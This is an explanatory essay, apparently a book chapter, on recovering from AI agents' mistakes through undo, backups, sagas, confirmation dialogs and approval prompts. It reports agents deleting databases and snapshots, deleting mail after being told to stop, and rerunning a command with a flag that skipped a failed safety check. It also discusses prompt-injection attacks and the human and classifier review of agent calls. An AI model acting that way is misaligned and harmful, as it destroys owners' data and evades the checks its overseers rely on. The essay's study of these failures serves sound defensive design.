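Snapshots can disappear in the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Code deleted a developer's database and its snapshots, erasing two and a half years of records.

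It is unclear whether an agent caused a similar loss in Swedish television. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* had been deleted from a server at the production company Mastiff. Its unnamed sources said that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated, attributed the deletion to human error and found no AI involvement (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

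Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders cannot check either version. In both versions, the edit could not be restored. TV4 blames a failed backup but has not explained why it failed. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

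| Case | Who or what deleted the data | Was the recovery copy within reach? | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | an agent | according to Crane, the volume's own backups were | the database, three days later |
| Windows junctions | an agent, according to the developer | yes, Git's history was in the project | nothing that TechRadar reports |
| Television edit | a person, according to TV4; an agent, according to *Aftonbladet*'s sources | unknown | the season, once editors have cut it again |

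These three cases show that the number of copies is a poor measure of safety. PocketOS nominally had several backups, and the developer had a full project history. A copy protects against a deletion only if it can't be removed by the same command or another command with the same access. Three cases that made the news don't establish how often such losses happen, and successful restorations rarely attract attention.

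### Drafts in closed tabs

Web browsers have something like a bin for closed tabs, which users can reopen. Waghmare and Sufi's experiment on lost drafts also compared two ways of recovering the text.

For each of two drafts, the researchers either opened the page again or reopened the closed tab with the browser's command. Some pages saved nothing, while others used session storage, which belongs to a single tab, or local storage, which remains after the tab is closed.

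| Where the draft was | Opening the page afresh | Reopening the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | lost | full draft | lost |
| Plain text box, session storage | lost | full draft | lost |
| Plain text box, saved locally after every change | full draft | full draft | full draft |
| Plain text box, saved locally after the first edit only | first edit | full draft | first edit |
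| Rich text editor, nothing saved | lost | lost | lost |

An agent that closed a tab by mistake and then opened the address again would find an empty text box. It might conclude that the draft was lost, although reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox would have restored it. The Replit agent made a similar error when it said that a rollback was impossible. If only the first edit is restored, the text box isn't empty, so someone who didn't write the draft may not notice that the rest is missing.

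Each result in the table was the same for both drafts and when Waghmare and Sufi repeated the test. They tested Safari through its normal desktop interface but automated the other two browsers, so the difference may not come from the browsers alone. They did not test crashes or drafts stored on a server. They therefore do not claim that a draft lost in one of these tests is impossible to recover by any means.

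Saving locally after every change worked because the copy did not depend on how the tab closed or how the user came back. The page's developer had set this up in advance.

### Who may purge

A developer can instruct an agent to move files to the trash instead of deleting them, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. Crane's agent had a rule against running destructive Git commands that the user had not requested. After deleting the volume, it cited this rule in its explanation and admitted that the deletion was worse than a destructive Git command.

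A harness can replace rm with a command that moves files to a bin, much as STRATUS moves files to a backup disk. But a script can delete files without calling rm, and the harness might not detect it. A service that enforces soft deletion protects its data more reliably because every request to delete that data has to go through the service. It can turn each request into a soft deletion, whether it comes from a person, an agent or a script that the agent started, and the agent doesn't have to know that the bin exists.

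This protection fails if the agent can also delete items permanently. An agent trying to free storage space may empty the bin as part of the job. Deleting the project or account that contains the bin can have the same effect. A service therefore has to separate permission to move items to the bin from permission to delete them permanently. Google does this for Gmail, where developers can request access that lets a program read, send and trash messages but not delete them permanently.

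TechRadar reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted and archived hundreds of messages even though she told it to stop. An agent that can move messages to the trash but can't permanently delete them can still do the same, but the owner can recover the deleted messages until the retention period ends.

In the release example, the agent deleted a folder of old drafts. If the folder was on a service that enforces soft deletion, the team can restore it no matter which command the agent used. If it was only on a laptop and the agent used `rm`, the team needs a backup. Soft deletion doesn't help with the price change, because the agent overwrote that value instead of deleting it.

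### The cost of keeping deleted data

Deleted data takes up space until the service purges it. If a team deletes 100 gigabytes a day and the recovery window is 30 days, the service holds about 3,000 gigabytes of deleted data at any time, or about 9,000 if the window is 90 days.

Agents can quickly increase the amount of deleted data a service has to keep. A single coding agent that builds a two-gigabyte program and deletes it 50 times a day adds 100 gigabytes to the trash daily. A service can save space by excluding temporary files that anyone can rebuild, but then someone has to decide which folders are temporary. If an agent puts its only copy of a result in one of those folders and then deletes it, the result can't be recovered from the trash.

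Keeping deleted data also creates a privacy risk. People who delete a medical letter or a list of passwords may assume it is gone, but anyone with access to the bin can still read it. Owners sometimes have good reason to purge such data at once. A service can let them do so through a separate login, not through the agent's token, to avoid giving the agent a way around the retention window.

The law can also require a purge. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. Writing a date in a deleted_at column hides a customer's record but does not erase it. The organisation also has to deal with copies in old versions and backups, which are deliberately hard to delete.

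Restoring a backup can reverse a lawful erasure. Suppose a company backs up a customer's data on Monday and erases the customer's record on Tuesday, and an agent deletes the whole database on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup brings the customer's data back, so the company needs a separate list of erasures to reapply after the restoration.

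## Effects that have already reached other people

Restoring a backup recovers a company's own data, but it can't remove an email from a customer's inbox. Text editors avoid this problem because nobody else has read an unsaved document. Agents send messages, make payments and publish text, so outsiders may act on a mistake before anyone tries to reverse it. Designers can delay an action, compensate for it afterwards, or return the system to an earlier state and redo everyone's later work.

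### Holding a message before it leaves

Many email programs show an "undo" button for a few seconds after the user sends a message. Gmail lets the user choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. During that time the message waits in a queue, and pressing the button removes it. The program needs no inverse operation because the message has not reached the recipient yet.

A delay of a few seconds can be enough when a person sends an email, because they may remember the missing attachment just after pressing "send". But an agent may send its email while nobody is watching. If people take an hour on average to notice a wrong price, the formula for retention windows implies that a 30-second delay lets them catch less than 1 per cent of such mistakes in time.

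A longer delay leaves more time to catch mistakes, but some actions can't wait. A newsletter can go out a few hours late, but a customer who is locked out of an account needs a reply now. An agent also needs the results of some actions before it can continue. For example, it can't choose hotel dates until the airline confirms the flight.

In the release example, no later step depends on the email to customers, so the harness could hold it until the task ends and let the team read it before it is sent. The harness should tell the agent that the email is waiting. If the tool returns "sent" and the team cancels the email, the agent's context contains a false statement, and the agent may later refer customers to an email they never received.

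### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a form of compensation to solve a problem of speed. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold on to data for so long that shorter ones have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem split it into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and let other users' transactions run in between. Each step has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. The whole sequence is called a saga, and it can end in two ways:

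- If every step succeeds, the database runs T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.
- If step j fails, the database runs T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁ and then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

The failed step needs no compensation because an unsuccessful transaction leaves no changes. The database compensates for the completed steps from newest to oldest, as in linear undo, because later steps may rely on earlier ones.

The drawback of this faster approach is that other people can see and act on each step before the saga finishes. Suppose a saga reserves the last seat on a flight, then releases it when a later step fails. A traveller who looked in the meantime would have seen a full flight and may have booked another. Releasing the seat does not cancel that booking.

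Engineers later used sagas for tasks that span several services. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes a trip whose bookings are in separate databases, so no single database can roll them all back. It also notes that a user who sees an error may try again and book everything twice.

A compensating step can fail as well. If a refund request times out, the software has to try again or call in a person. Trying again is safe only if the payment service can recognise the second request as a repeat.

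### Correcting the email to customers

The agent's work on the release can be written as a saga of four steps.

| Step | What the agent did | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edited the shared settings file | remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's |
| 2 | deleted the old drafts | restore them from the bin or a backup |
| 3 | changed the price from 40 to 45 | set it back to 40 if it is still 45 |
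| 4 | emailed the price of 45 to customers | email a correction |

A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails. All four of these steps succeeded, so someone on the team has to discover the wrong price and start the compensation.

Undoing the steps in the usual order, from newest to oldest, would also cause a problem here. The harness would first send customers a correction giving the price as 40 while the shop was still charging 45, so it should restore the price before sending the correction. Reverse order suits steps that build on one another, but a message about the state of a system should go out once that state is correct.

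To correct an email that gave the wrong price, the harness needs a record of who received it. If the harness uses the current customer list instead, it will miss people who have since left the list and confuse new customers who never saw the wrong price.

Several effects remain after the correction arrives:

- Customers who ordered at 45 have each paid 5 too much. If there are 200 of them and each bought one item, the company owes 1,000 in refunds.
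- Some customers may have seen the higher price and bought from a competitor. The correction doesn't bring back those sales, and the company probably can't count them.
- Anyone who received the first email from a friend gets no correction.

It is doubtful that this is compensation in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, which requires a knowable cost, because the lost sales are hard to measure. If the agent had announced too low a price, the company would have to honour it or cancel orders that customers had placed in good faith.

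### Rewind, repair and replay

Aaron Brown and David Patterson, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, designed an undo system for people who run servers. They proposed it in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002) and described a working version for a mail server in *Undo for Operators* (2003).

Suppose an operator installs a faulty spam filter and finds out three days later that it has been deleting good mail. Restoring the server from an old backup removes the filter but loses three days of everyone's messages. Brown and Patterson's system avoids this by recording each request before it reaches the mail server, such as delivering a message or moving one to a folder. Recovery then has three stages:

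1. The system rewinds the server's storage to a point before the mistake.
2. The operator repairs the server, in this case by removing the filter.
3. The system replays the recorded requests on the repaired server. The good messages now arrive, and users' own changes to their mailboxes return.

The record has to contain what people asked for rather than the changes the server made on its disk, because replaying the disk changes would delete the good mail again. The method resembles the script model of selective undo, but the operator can change the program that runs the script as well as the state it starts from.

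After a repair, the server may no longer match what users have already seen. For example, if an operator adds a virus filter during the repair, the filter might remove an email that somebody read yesterday. The system records enough of what users saw to detect such differences during the replay, and it leaves the user a message explaining the change. This makes the mailbox understandable, but the user still knows what the removed email said, and if they opened an infected attachment, rewinding the mail server does not clean their computer.

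Email suits this method because people are used to messages that arrive late or out of order, and an explanation is often enough. The prototype also stored incoming mail for its own users, so it could reach the people who had seen the earlier state. A company that has emailed strangers may not be able to do that.

In Brown and Patterson's tests, recording the requests added only a small overhead to the mail server, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of records. These results suggest that the method's overhead and storage needs were manageable even in 2003, but they don't show how often operators would find the right repair.

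In the release example, the company could rewind its shop to before the price change, keep the price at 40 and replay the customers' orders. This would preserve the orders, which restoring a checkpoint would erase. An order that originally came to 45 would now come to 40, so comparing the two totals would also show who is due a refund. But the replay must update only the shop's own records, without calling the payment service.

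An agent's work is harder to replay. If the harness repeats the recorded call that sent the email, customers receive the wrong price of 45 again, because the call contains the finished text. If it instead gives the agent the original instruction again, the agent can write the right price but may also do other things differently.

### Cancelling a trip with SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan and carry out a task together. In its main example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. If the flight home is unavailable, the system cancels the other four bookings in reverse order and then makes a new plan.

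The system saves booking references, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the agents' contexts, because models can overlook details in a long context. It also records which bookings depend on one another, so it can replan only the part of the trip that a problem affects.

Chang and Geng describe full compensation as a return to the original state, but the cancellations they describe can involve fees. If it costs $200 to cancel the outbound flight and $50 to cancel each of the other three bookings, the traveller loses $350 and has no trip. Flying home a day later might be cheaper. An agent should therefore compare the cost of compensation with the cost of continuing before it cancels anything.

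Their experiments, run in March 2025, tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding, and did not involve any bookings. In one wedding problem, a traffic accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan.

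This error matters for compensation because a system that loses track of completed steps can't identify which ones to reverse. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions that later planning can't change. Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although they also call o1's new schedule feasible. They compare individual schedules and give no success rates, so the experiments provide little evidence of how reliably agents would carry out cancellations.

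Kang and colleagues later adapted SagaLLM's list of compensating actions for the customer-service tasks they used to test POLAR. The adaptation raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and domain, including four of the six on airline tasks. They did not check that it reproduced the original system faithfully, and the task scores do not show whether the compensating actions worked.

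### When a restored agent pays twice

An agent restored to a checkpoint may repeat a payment it made after that checkpoint was saved. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Payment services have a safeguard against duplicate payments from ordinary retries. The program that makes a payment attaches an identifier to the request, and the service stores the identifier with its reply. If the connection drops and the program sends the same request again, the service recognises the identifier and returns the stored reply without moving any money.

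| Request | Identifier | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| first payment of $500 | A17 | pays Bob |
| an ordinary program's retry | A17 | returns the first reply |
| a restored agent's retry | K52 | pays Bob again |

The safeguard relies on the program repeating the request exactly. A model writes the request again for each retry and may generate a new identifier or word the payment reference differently, in which case the bank treats the retry as a separate payment. Making the model always choose the most likely next piece of text does not fully prevent this, because small rounding differences in the computation can still change the output.

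Zheng and colleagues tested restoring an agent from a checkpoint in a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint made a duplicate transfer, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. They used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, so the result does not show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each outside action happened exactly once.

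A harness can reduce the risk by creating the identifier itself and saving it where a rollback can't erase it. It can also save the bank's reply and give it to the restored agent instead of making the call again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a recovery system that supplies cached responses for this purpose.

However, the harness has to detect whether two calls represent the same payment. If it treats every $500 transfer to Bob as a repeat, it also blocks legitimate new payments, such as next month's rent. If it compares step numbers, it may miss a repeat when the restored agent takes one more step than before to reach the payment.

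Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare the new call with the saved one. If the two have the same purpose, the agent receives the saved reply. If the recipient differs, the harness blocks the call until there is an explicit decision to start a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not tested an implementation and acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

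The harness can also include the payment in the notes it keeps after a rollback, because the rollback does not undo it.

### How many systems offer rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Of the 435 works classified, 27 (about 6 per cent) offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Ding and colleagues found no work in their collection that reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information has become corrupted, or what resources it requires.

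The figure of 27 works offering rollback is an estimate. A second person classified a sample of 236 works, and of the 19 that at least one classifier marked as offering rollback, the two agreed on only 11. Such disagreements are too small to change the contrast with retrieval, since even three times as many works with rollback would be less than a third of the number that deal with retrieval.

The count combines three abilities that differ greatly in difficulty.

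| Kind of rollback | What it reverses | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| internal | information the agent has stored | the agent's memory that the price is 45 |
| workflow | the completed steps of a partly finished task | the settings, drafts and price, if the agent stopped before the email |
| external | an effect that has already happened outside the agent | the email and the orders that followed |

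Ding and colleagues say that external rollback is the rarest kind, but they don't count it separately. A claim that an agent "supports rollback" may therefore mean only that the agent can restore its own memory.

The team has to correct both the outside effects and the agent's memory. If it restores the price and writes to the customers but leaves the memory unchanged, the agent may announce 45 again in the next newsletter.

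Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation for memory features in products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code. Users can often inspect and delete what the agent remembers, but the documentation rarely describes a way to reverse outside actions that a memory influenced. After deleting the wrong price from the agent's memory, the team would probably still have to search the sent mail to find which customers had received that price.

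## Confirmation dialogs

Nobody can recall an email after a customer has read it, so a wrong one has to be stopped before it is sent. A confirmation dialog holds an action until someone answers a question about it. When a user chooses "delete", for example, the program opens a box asking whether to delete the file, and deletes it only if the user agrees. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a guide for designers of Windows 7 programs, describes the box as modal, meaning the user has to answer before doing anything else in the program.

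A confirmation dialog appears before anything has changed, so it needs no record of the earlier state and no inverse action. It therefore works for emails and payments as well as files. The drawback is that someone has to notice the mistake before there is a result to look at, whereas undo lets people see the result first.

### Why people confirm the wrong thing

A confirmation dialog opens just after the user has asked for something, when they are usually certain they want it. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) that people then think about the action and overlook the object it affects. Someone who has selected the wrong file and pressed "delete" does want to delete a file, so they answer yes.

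Norman had studied such errors since the 1980s. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, from 1983, he defined a slip as a case in which the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. His book contrasts slips with mistakes, in which people carry out their plan correctly but the plan is wrong. Two examples from his own writing show why a dialog helps more with slips:

- He means to type a capital W but holds down the Command key instead of Shift, which is the shortcut for closing a window. He expected a letter and gets a dialog, so he is surprised, reads it and cancels.
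- He has finished with a window of temporary notes and closes it without saving. A different window is active, so the command applies to that one. He was expecting a dialog, so he accepts it without reading and loses his work.

A confirmation dialog works only when the user doesn't expect it, even though the dialog could be identical when they do. Norman recommends displaying both the action and its object prominently. He also suggests that when a user chooses not to save, the program could secretly keep the text and offer it again later, which is a form of undo.

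### The case for undo

In "Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo" (*A List Apart*, 2007), the interface designer Aza Raskin made a related argument based on habit. People who close a program many times learn to click "close" and "OK" as a single movement, so they answer the warning before thinking about it. Raskin expected a louder or brighter warning to make this worse, because people would hurry to get rid of it. He preferred Gmail's design, which deletes a message without asking and shows a link to restore it.

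David Platt's *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* had gone further in 2005, calling for designers to abolish confirmation altogether. Platt wrote that he had never seen anyone click "No" in relief. This is weak evidence, since people who catch a slip are usually alone when they do, and in Norman's capital W example the dialog worked. But Platt's harshest criticism, of dialogs for actions that the user could simply undo, is harder to answer.

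Better-designed confirmations reduce accidents but do not eliminate them. In *Are You Sure Versus Undo* (UXmatters, 2020), a columnist describes putting the confirmation question on the list row the user wanted to remove. The list ignored a second tap on that row for a tenth of a second, which prevented the most likely accidents. Some users still deleted items by accident, and others failed to complete a removal they wanted.

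A dialog also takes time whenever someone uses the command, while undo, such as restoring a file from the trash, takes time only after an error. Suppose an office worker deletes 20 files on each of 240 working days, and each dialog takes two seconds. That adds up to 2 hours and 40 minutes a year. If one deletion in 500 is wrong and the dialog prevents a fifth of the wrong ones, it saves about two files a year, and the worker spends roughly 80 minutes on dialogs for each file saved.

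### Evidence on habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Researchers have studied it mainly with consent forms and security warnings, which, like confirmation dialogs, interrupt the user with a question.

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying three features. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to agree, although research in social psychology had suggested that a polite request would make them more likely to. Böhme and Köpsell argue that compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept such boxes blindly, and that the unusual wording interrupted the habit. The experiment shows that wording changed people's answers, but the role of licence agreements is an inference.

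*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures. Activity dropped less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also found that people habituated less to polymorphic warnings.

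*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), a later brain-imaging study, followed people over a five-day working week. The pattern of habituation held throughout, and the polymorphic design kept its advantage.

Less visual activity may mean only that people recognise a familiar picture faster, not that they make worse decisions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence of what people do. In a three-week field experiment, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings substantially less often over time. Among participants who saw changing warnings, the decline was much slower, and the warnings kept most of their effect after three weeks.

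These results support Raskin's claim about habit but not his view that redesigning warnings is futile. However, a new colour or layout only makes people more likely to look at the dialog. If the dialog doesn't identify the file, looking more carefully won't show them that it's the wrong one.

### Rare actions and typed names

The case against dialogs is weakest for actions that are both rare and irreversible. People who close a bank account once in ten years have no habit of clicking through the warning, and a two-second delay hardly matters. *Forgive the User*, from the guidelines for the Linux desktop GNOME, recommends asking for confirmation only if an action is very dangerous and can't be undone, and warns that frequent dialogs teach people to ignore them. Microsoft considers a confirmation most useful when the user has to make a choice that they can't make later.

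Some programs require more than a click to confirm an action. To delete a character in the game Guild Wars, the player has to type the character's name. Raskin objects that this takes work, annoys people and shifts their attention from the decision to the typing. He accepts that the work and annoyance matter little for something players do rarely.

His objection about attention is strongest when the required text is arbitrary, such as the fifth word of a sentence. Typing the object's name makes the user attend to what Norman says they overlook. A player who meant to delete an old character but selected their favourite would have to type the favourite's name. This protection is weaker if the program displays the name next to the input field, because the player can copy it without thinking.

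Requiring people to type a name to confirm an action does not help those who are wrong about what the name refers to. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume, for example, could have typed its name correctly and still lost the database.

### Approving an agent's calls

Coding agents use the same design when the harness holds a tool call until a person approves it. These prompts ought to work better than ordinary dialogs, because someone supervising an agent may be seeing the command for the first time, while people who delete a file have already decided to do so when the box appears.

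Users approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of calls. Anthropic notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they scrutinise some requests. But people can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate for plans is hard to compare with the approval rate for calls.

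Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic tested reviewers more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

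The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier, here a language model that judges each call, takes the place of the human approver. The published totals imply the following results:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

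The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the research on habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. Since even the early figure is low, most of these testers would probably still have approved the dangerous command if the harness had shown far fewer prompts.

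Results may be better in real work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. An independent study of developers working on their own projects would be more informative.

The classifier is also less reliable on subtler cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic does not recommend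 replacing careful human review of important systems with auto mode.

### Can reversibility classes reduce the number of prompts?

If frequent prompts make people careless, a harness could prompt only for calls that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with their reversibility classes. They counted how many times different rules would have stopped the agent for approval across 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

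In 1,209 of these runs, the agent was doing ordinary work. In the rest, somebody had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to specific calls, and they checked whether each rule would have held those calls.

| When the harness requires approval | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack calls held, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| only for calls with severe effects | 1,087 | 9 |
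| for every call that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| according to the classes, treating web pages as harmless to read | 1,891 | 18 |
| according to the classes, with extra checks after reading web pages | 1,904 | 29 |
| the same, but with some files saved before changes | 1,903 | 29 |

The classes did not reduce the burden, as the full version produced nine more prompts than the simple rule about changes. The full version includes extra checks that require approval when an agent that has read a web page then tries to send data to a destination not on an approved list. Without these checks, the classes produced only four fewer prompts than the simple rule. The checks accounted for all 11 additional attack calls that the full version held.

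The classes can remove a confirmation prompt only if a call changes something and the harness can restore the earlier state exactly. Such calls were rare in the recorded tasks. Saving files beforehand removed one prompt, because only one file change in the ordinary runs met the conditions for a private backup. The results might be better for a coding agent, which spends much of its time editing files under version control. Claude Code's auto mode already lets edits inside the project go ahead without review because those files are under version control.

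Under the full version, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Nobody answered the prompts in this replay, so it measures how often a harness would pause to ask, not how many attacks people would prevent. If approvers refused dangerous calls at the rate in Anthropic's study, the 29 prompts would prevent about four attacks.

### When the agent answers the question

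An agent can also encounter a confirmation dialog itself, such as an "Are you sure?" box in an application it operates through the screen. Many command-line programs wait for the user to type "yes" but also accept a flag, such as --yes or --force, that gives the answer in advance. The flag is useful in scripts that run unattended.

Anthropic describes a case from its internal log in which a pre-deployment check failed and the agent reran the command with a flag that skipped the check. Auto mode blocks this kind of retry. One incident shows that agents can override a safety check but not how often they do.

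The brain-imaging studies concern human vision, so they do not establish that a model becomes habituated to dialogs. Norman's argument about the wrong object may apply to agents, since it requires only a mistaken belief. If an agent believes that a volume belongs to the test environment, a box that repeats the volume's name gives it no reason to reconsider. If the box also shows that the live shop wrote to the volume two seconds ago, the context contains a fact that contradicts the belief, though the model might still overlook it.

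Typing the target's name to confirm an action is a weaker safeguard with an agent than with a person. The tedious typing gives a person time to reconsider, but an agent can copy the name from the dialog into its next call. A service that requires a human decision therefore has to collect the answer somewhere the agent can't reach, such as behind a separate login. A confirmation link sent by email isn't enough if the agent can read the owner's inbox.

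### What an approver needs to see

An approver often can't judge a tool call from its text alone. They also need to know exactly what it will affect, how far the effects will reach, and whether anyone can reverse them.

Anthropic's log contains examples of problems with both target and scope. One user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a Git project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt that showed the job's owner in the first case, or the server's name in the second, would have helped the user spot the problem.

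In the release example, the harness could add the following information to three of the agent's calls. The figures are invented.

| The agent's call | What the approver also needs to know |
|---|---|
| set the price to 45 | the current price is 40; the change affects the live shop; the harness has saved the old price, but orders at the new price may need refunds |
| delete the folder of drafts | it contains 312 files, the newest from yesterday; the command skips the trash; the last backup is three days old |
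| email the customer list | 5,000 people will receive it; the message gives the price as 45; nobody can recall it |

The harness should get these facts from the shop, the disk and the mailing list, because the agent's description may repeat the error that led to the call. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's messages from its classifier to prevent the agent from persuading it to approve an action. The classifier now receives the project's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and human approvers need to see that status too.

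The harness should verify that a usable copy exists before it describes an action as recoverable, because approvers may take less care if they wrongly believe the action can be undone.

More detail also takes longer to read, so people are unlikely to study every prompt if a harness attaches full descriptions to hundreds of them. Automatic checks can pick out some of the calls that deserve attention. Norman gives the example of someone who wants to send a million Korean won, worth about 1,000 dollars, but types the million into the dollar field. A bank could query the payment because it is far larger than the customer's usual ones. A similar check would catch a price of 4,500 in the release example, but 45 is close enough to 40 to look normal.

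Approving an agent's plan before it starts could help catch errors. If the plan includes a product's new price, for example, an approver who knows the right price can correct a mistake before the agent changes the database or writes to customers. The approver still has to check the agent's later tool calls for wrong targets, because a plan to "update the price and notify customers" does not specify which database or mailing list the agent will use.

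## Who notices the mistake

If an approver lets the wrong price through, the team can still correct it, but only once somebody notices. The person supervising an agent may not be looking, so it matters whether the agent or another part of the system can detect the error.

### How people notice their own errors

People detect an error by comparing what happened with what should have happened. This is easy with a slip, such as typing "cst" for "cat", because the person still has the intended word in mind and sees the wrong one on the screen at once. With a mistaken plan, the result matches the intention, so the person notices nothing wrong. Someone who wrongly believes the price is 45 and types 45 sees what they expected. They can discover the error only from something outside their plan, such as a price list or a customer's complaint.

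People catch slips more often than mistaken plans. Allwood (1984) found that people solving statistics problems were better at catching errors in carrying out a method than errors in choosing one. In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen (1994) classified how people realised their errors, using a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes that ranged from faulty movements to memory lapses and errors of judgement. A diary can contain only errors that its writer noticed, so the study can't show how many errors people miss.

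Delegating a task to an agent takes away much of what makes slips easy to catch.

| Error | What the person can compare the result with | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| A person means to type 40 and types 45 | the number they have in mind | on the screen in front of them |
| A person types 45, believing it is right | only their own wrong belief | on the screen in front of them |
| An agent sets the price to 45 | the right price, if they know it | in a database that nobody may have open |

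The agent may have simply misread something, but the supervisor is no better able to catch a misreading than a mistaken plan. The supervisor never chose the number 45, so they have no fresh intention to compare it with.

People often press undo because they have noticed a problem, so Akers and colleagues (2009) used undo events to find usability problems. This method can't find errors that nobody noticed. Similarly, if an agent's log contains no undo events, the agent may have made no mistakes or may not have detected the ones it made.

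Designers can still influence how often people notice mistakes. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter in *The Human Contribution*, argues that human thinking is hard to change, but that people's surroundings can make errors less likely and easier to detect. Experiments with tools and interfaces show that agents also depend on their surroundings.

### Agents that repair their own errors

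Agents that operate applications through the screen often recover from errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and worked across several applications. The runs contain 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 (52 per cent).

In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Duan and colleagues found that in 553 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed that it had recognised the mistake, either by writing that something was wrong or by taking an action clearly aimed at fixing it.

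In the other 172 cases, the error went away as the agent continued. For example, an agent might switch repeatedly between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product. Its record contains no sign that it identified the loop as an error.

The recovery rate varied with the model and the task.

| Model | Tasks | Errors | Share recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
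|---|---|---|---|---|
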